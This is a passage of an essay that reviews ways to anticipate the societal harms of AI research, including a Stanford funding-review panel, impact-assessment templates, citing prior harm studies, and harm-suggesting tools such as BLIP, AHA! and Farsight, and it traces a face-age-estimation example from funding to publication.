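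The funder chooses projects on merit and passes them to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panelists read each proposal. They can suggest changes, ask for a reply or, as a last resort, advise the funder not to support the project. The researchers get no money until the review ends. In the first year, the panel asked for a reply from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported all 41.

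One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out, who often come from poorer families. The team replied that solving this was one of the project's aims and committed to working with experts in educational equity throughout. An author who noticed the same problem on the day of a conference deadline could only have warned readers about it.

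The panel raised issues the researchers had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 smaller projects. Researchers from 23 of those projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again. The interviews were less impressive. Only four of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change, though one of the four was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun.

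Even four in 16 (25%) is higher than the 17% of flagged papers in which Nishi and colleagues found changes to methods or procedures. That fits the idea that plans are easier to change than finished work. But Nishi and colleagues compared two versions of each paper, while the Stanford researchers described their own projects. Bernstein and colleagues also did not measure how the researchers approached ethics beforehand, and some had applied for the grant because of the review.

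One engineer recalled that the Stanford team did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel, so it spent "two hours" thinking of bad ways to use its technology. Most of the NeurIPS authors surveyed in 2020 spent less time on their statements, but when the work was done probably matters more than how long it took. The Stanford team could still change its plans, and it knew that somebody would read the result.

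Stanford HAI, the university institute that awards the grants, reports in *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024) that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and privacy in 45%. These subjects are also common in conference statements, so early review may do more to make researchers act on known harms than to uncover new kinds.

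For example, one team planned to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. From the examples on the application form, the team realised that someone could use the software to design poisons. The team offered to publicise the intended uses and monitor users, but the panel wanted stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for more help.

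Few funders give applicants this much reason to discuss harm. Prunkl and colleagues point out that funders' criteria tend to mention only benefits, such as meeting "societal needs". The Stanford scholars urged the US National Science Foundation to ask applicants about harms too. Their own panel, however, consisted of academics from one university, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation.

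### Assessment templates

Research teams without a panel can use a template to examine their own work. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) developed one with 25 researchers, most of them in industry, and 16 specialists. It has 16 questions about the project, its uses, the people it could affect, its benefits and harms, and possible remedies. Researchers consider harm from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse, and can move back and forth between the questions on impact.

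Fifteen interns at a large technology company tried the template for a week on their current projects. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 14 of them thought it could help them draft an impact statement. One intern, who was building a tool for blind people, had assumed the tool could do no harm. While filling in the template, the intern found unintended consequences and decided to change the design.

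Only seven of the 15 interns agreed that they would use the template again. The main objections were that it was long and did not suit every field. An intern working on reinforcement learning theory found most of the impact questions irrelevant and wrote 147 words in total, about the length of a typical NeurIPS statement in 2020. Deng and colleagues did not assess the quality of the answers, because doing so would have revealed details of unpublished research. The results therefore show what the interns thought of the template, but not whether they identified harms correctly.

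A template can correct some misunderstandings. All but two of the 25 researchers confused harm to society with research integrity or the welfare of study participants. Stanford applicants made a similar mistake, and the statements for 14 of the 35 smaller projects covered matters that belonged with the university's ethics board. Deng and colleagues therefore made an introductory video that explains the difference.

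Other problems come from the workplace. A junior researcher on a face-swapping project worried about misuse, especially by people under 18, but said nothing for fear of being a "buzz killer" in front of an excited manager. Another researcher described a product team that had built a model into new features before the paper explaining the model's limitations came out, so a statement in that paper would have reached the team too late.

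The wording of a template also affects which harms people notice. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) divided 38 students into teams and had each team assess an imaginary video chatbot, either for general use or for interviewing job applicants. The teams used templates from the US government, the Canadian government or Microsoft. Students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of users.

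Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. No team discussed the chatbot without a template, so they might have done the same after any group discussion. The differences between templates are more informative. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their top concerns, and nobody else did. Several who used the American template worried about children, and it was the only one of the three with a question about them.

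The results suggest that a good question can draw attention to a neglected harm. They also suggest that if every stage uses the same template, each group of readers will probably miss whatever the template's designers left out.

### Citing people who have studied the harm

Jessica Hullman (2024), one of Nanayakkara's co-authors, proposed in a blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, that authors discuss impacts as part of related work. They would cite research on the ethical or social effects of similar technology and add their own views where they thought that research had left something out.

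The proposal uses skills and expectations that authors already have. Machine learning researchers may know little about social problems, but they know how to find and summarise papers, and they expect reviewers to object if they leave out an important one. It is also harder for them to play down a danger that another scholar has described. Since many authors write about related work early, some might find a problem in time to change their project, although Hullman was less confident about this.

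Citing earlier research can make a warning more useful. Readers of Spence's 2020 warning about polygenic scores could look up the research behind it and judge whether the warning applied.

A commenter on the post objected that authors would rush to find any critical paper before the deadline and copy one another's citations, whatever their quality. Scholars might race to write the standard critique of each popular method. Hullman accepted that this could happen but doubted it would be so widespread. Reviewers could discourage it by requiring a sentence on why the cited harm applies to the new method. The citations would still leave out harms nobody has studied, which are the ones authors most need other people's help to see.

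### Software that suggests harms

Software can search for harms more widely than an author can in two hours. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that uses a language model to find and summarise harmful consequences of technology in articles from four publications, including WIRED. Nine researchers listed all the consequences they could think of in their own field, then searched online, and then used BLIP.

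Participants listed an average of 6.1 consequences from memory, 3.9 more by searching and another 7 with BLIP. The seven additions are more impressive because BLIP always came last, after participants had used up their most obvious ideas. But they chose those seven from a catalogue, so the count does not show that they thought more deeply. Pang and colleagues found that eight of the 50 summaries they checked were inaccurate, and an author who did not open the original article could easily repeat a mistake.

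AHA!, by contrast, generates descriptions of possible harms from imagined situations. A user describes a planned system, such as one that screens job applicants, and chooses ways in which it could fail. The software lists people who might be affected and pairs each with every failure. For each pair, it writes the start of a story, for example about a qualified applicant the system rejected. Online workers and a language model then describe the harm that follows.

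In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) collected 4,113 examples of possible harms for five systems from workers and a model. The workers' and the model's examples covered different types of harm, and the combined set was more varied than either alone. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed. They also warned that users might have to review harms instead of thinking of them, which is demanding work. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the roughly 820 examples for one system would take nearly seven hours.

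Farsight is a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions to a language model. It shows them news reports about similar applications and suggests uses, affected people and harms, which they can edit. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the tool with 42 people and found, encouragingly, that they were better at identifying harms on their own afterwards. However, the tool does not help users reduce the harms they find.

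BLIP bases its suggestions on reported events, so they have some evidence behind them, but it misses harms that nobody has reported. AHA! can suggest new harms but gives little indication of how likely they are. Newer language models would probably summarise articles more accurately than those Pang and colleagues used, but an author would still have to judge which harms apply to the research.

### When a language model drafts the statement

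Some authors also have AI write their statements, as the interviews by Hantke and colleagues showed. It is hard to tell from authors' disclosures how common this is. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosures of AI use in 40% of papers accepted by EMNLP in 2025 and 64% of those submitted to ICLR for 2026. Authors most often reported using AI to polish text and edit code, but these reports do not show whether AI wrote their impact statements.

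A machine-written statement can still inform readers if it describes a real harm correctly, but it is much less likely to show that the authors reflected on their work or changed it. Readers could once assume that someone who described a harm precisely had probably thought about it. Detail is now a poor sign of effort because a language model can produce precise descriptions for almost any paper in seconds.

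*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes the instructions given to a language model in a tool that suggests risks. The instructions rule out vague answers such as "Creates bias in the system" and offer "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a better example. The second answer is more useful because a researcher could test it. But unless somebody does, it is a guess, and printing it in a paper could make it look like a finding.

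Authors could keep some of the benefit of reflection by listing harms themselves before they ask a model for more. The professionals who tried AHA! disagreed about whether to use it at the start or as a second check. Starting without it seems better for reflection, though authors who find the task difficult may need suggestions to begin. Conferences could also ask authors to report at least one relevant result from their own experiments, such as the group for which their system made the most errors. Authors would have to measure this themselves, even if a model helped with the wording.

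### Why publish a statement as well?

People who later use a team's research will not normally see its funding review or completed template, but they can read a published statement. One Stanford team was developing a way to detect stress at work, and the review panel discussed how employers might use it to monitor staff. In response, the team agreed to explain its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, which would bring them to the attention of other developers.

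Conference rules also apply to authors whose funders and employers require no ethical assessment. A team without an ethics panel or template must still consider societal impact to publish at ICML. It may write only a stock sentence, but the rule covers people who would not volunteer for a more demanding assessment.

*Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (Olteanu et al., 2023) argues that researchers who study the ethics of AI should also write impact statements, because their work can create its own risks. The organisers of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency made a similar argument in 2024, when they encouraged authors to include an "adverse impact statement". The argument is persuasive because people who mean well may be especially slow to look for harm in their own work.

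Deng and colleagues followed this advice by using their template to assess the template itself. They warned that researchers might gain false confidence from it, or treat filling it in as a substitute for acting on the harms. Companies might also use it to look more responsible than they are. These warnings would help a team choosing an assessment method, and the team might not have thought of them if the paper had described only the template's benefits.

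### A face-analysis paper from funding to publication

One Stanford applicant proposed a facial recognition system and acknowledged that it might make mistakes. The applicant suggested letting users report errors, but did not discuss whether the system would misidentify some groups more often than others.

A funding panel could raise that question about the age estimator before the team collects any photographs. The team could then set aside money for a more varied collection and ask parents for consent. A political scientist on the panel might ask who else would want to know people's ages. A border agency might use the software to decide whether a young asylum seeker is a child. An adult whom a shop wrongly turns away can show a passport, but if the software overestimates the age of a 16-year-old who has no papers, the teenager might end up in accommodation for adults.

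During the project, a template could prompt the team to consider people who never buy alcohol, including the children in the photographs, and accidental misuse, such as a shop treating an estimate of 18.2 years as proof of age. The team might then test how often the software mistakes 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, instead of reporting only its average error across all ages.

Software that searches the news might find failures of face-analysis systems, and a tool like AHA! might suggest the case of an adult whose illness makes them look younger. When writing about related work, the team could cite the Gender Shades findings on darker-skinned women. Those findings should lead the team to check combinations of sex and skin colour, since separate averages could hide the problem. If the team finds Gender Shades only while writing the paper, it may still have time to run this check but not to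 collect better data.

The published statement could then report that the software judged 17-year-old boys from one ethnic group to be adults twice as often as other 17-year-olds. It could also warn border agencies not to use the estimates to decide whether someone is a child. Five years later, an asylum seeker's lawyer would probably have no access to the grant application or the completed template, but could read the paper and use the result to challenge the agency's decision.

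Ethics reviewers at the conference might still notice that the team had obtained consent from parents but not from the older teenagers. By then, the team would have to contact the teenagers again or remove their photographs. If nobody at any of these stages had spoken to young asylum seekers, they might all have missed how an age dispute affects a child's schooling or access to relatives.

### Paperwork, reliance and reassurance

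Using every tool could mean describing the same harm four or five times. One Stanford researcher said the final round of replies felt "a little bit like busy work" and that the process was too similar to the university's existing ethics review. Completing the template for each of the 24,661 papers submitted to ICML in 2026 would take about 33,000 hours, if each paper took as long as the interns' average. That is more than 16 years of full-time work for one person, and much of it would be spent on theoretical papers that the template doesn't suit.

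Teams could avoid most of the duplication by keeping one document and updating it as the project develops. The funder would see the first version, and the team would publish a short extract from the last. Specialists who advised Deng and colleagues wanted assessment templates to fit into companies' existing procedures. The security researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues generally liked the idea of a single group reviewing ethics across conferences, though they expected practical difficulties. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that an initial staff check could halve the number of proposals that faculty had to review, because many carry little risk.

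Having several checks can also make people less careful at each one. Many of the industry researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed left the harms to product teams. A computational biologist saw no need to worry about bioweapons, expecting the government to notice anyone building them. Similarly, a conference reviewer might assume that a funding panel had already dealt with any danger in a paper.

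If three independent checks each caught half of all harms, only one harm in eight would get past all three. But if the checkers relied on one another and each caught only a fifth, about half of the harms would get through, the same as with one careful check. Using the same list of questions each time would have a similar effect, because the checks would tend to miss the same harms.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends telling authors that they remain responsible even after an ethics board has reviewed their work, since they may notice problems the board missed. One tool can also help reviewers find gaps in another. Jinnath and Zhao want reviewers to examine checklist answers more closely when a paper does not discuss risks, which would work better than letting a completed checklist excuse the omission.

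False reassurance is harder to prevent, because a paper that has passed more checks will look safer. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their panel could approve a healthcare algorithm that later proves racially biased. One medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel should have if it would face no consequences for such a mistake. Authors should therefore avoid citing approval as evidence that their work is harmless. "We tested the system on adults but not on children" is more useful to a reader than "This project passed ethics review".

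### Measuring the combination

None of these studies measured whether a published statement works better alongside the other tools. The Stanford results come closest. The panel found new issues in 26 of 35 projects whose researchers had already written about the risks, which is good evidence that a statement and a panel together identify more concerns than a statement alone. The results do not show how many of those concerns would have become real harms, or whether they appeared in the published papers.

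AHA! combined online workers with a language model, but Buçinca and colleagues did not study how authors used the results in impact statements. Deng and colleagues suggested comparing statements by researchers who did and did not use their template. Hullman thought researchers could also test whether authors find it easier to write a good statement as part of related work.

A funder could test early review by offering it to a randomly chosen half of a group of applied projects. When the papers came out, judges who did not know which teams had received the review could compare the research with the original plans and assess how specific the statements were. To measure what publishing the statements adds, the judges would also need to give potential users the papers with and without them and see whether the users' decisions differed. The funder should record how much time the process took researchers,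 because a small improvement might not justify another hour of paperwork for every team.
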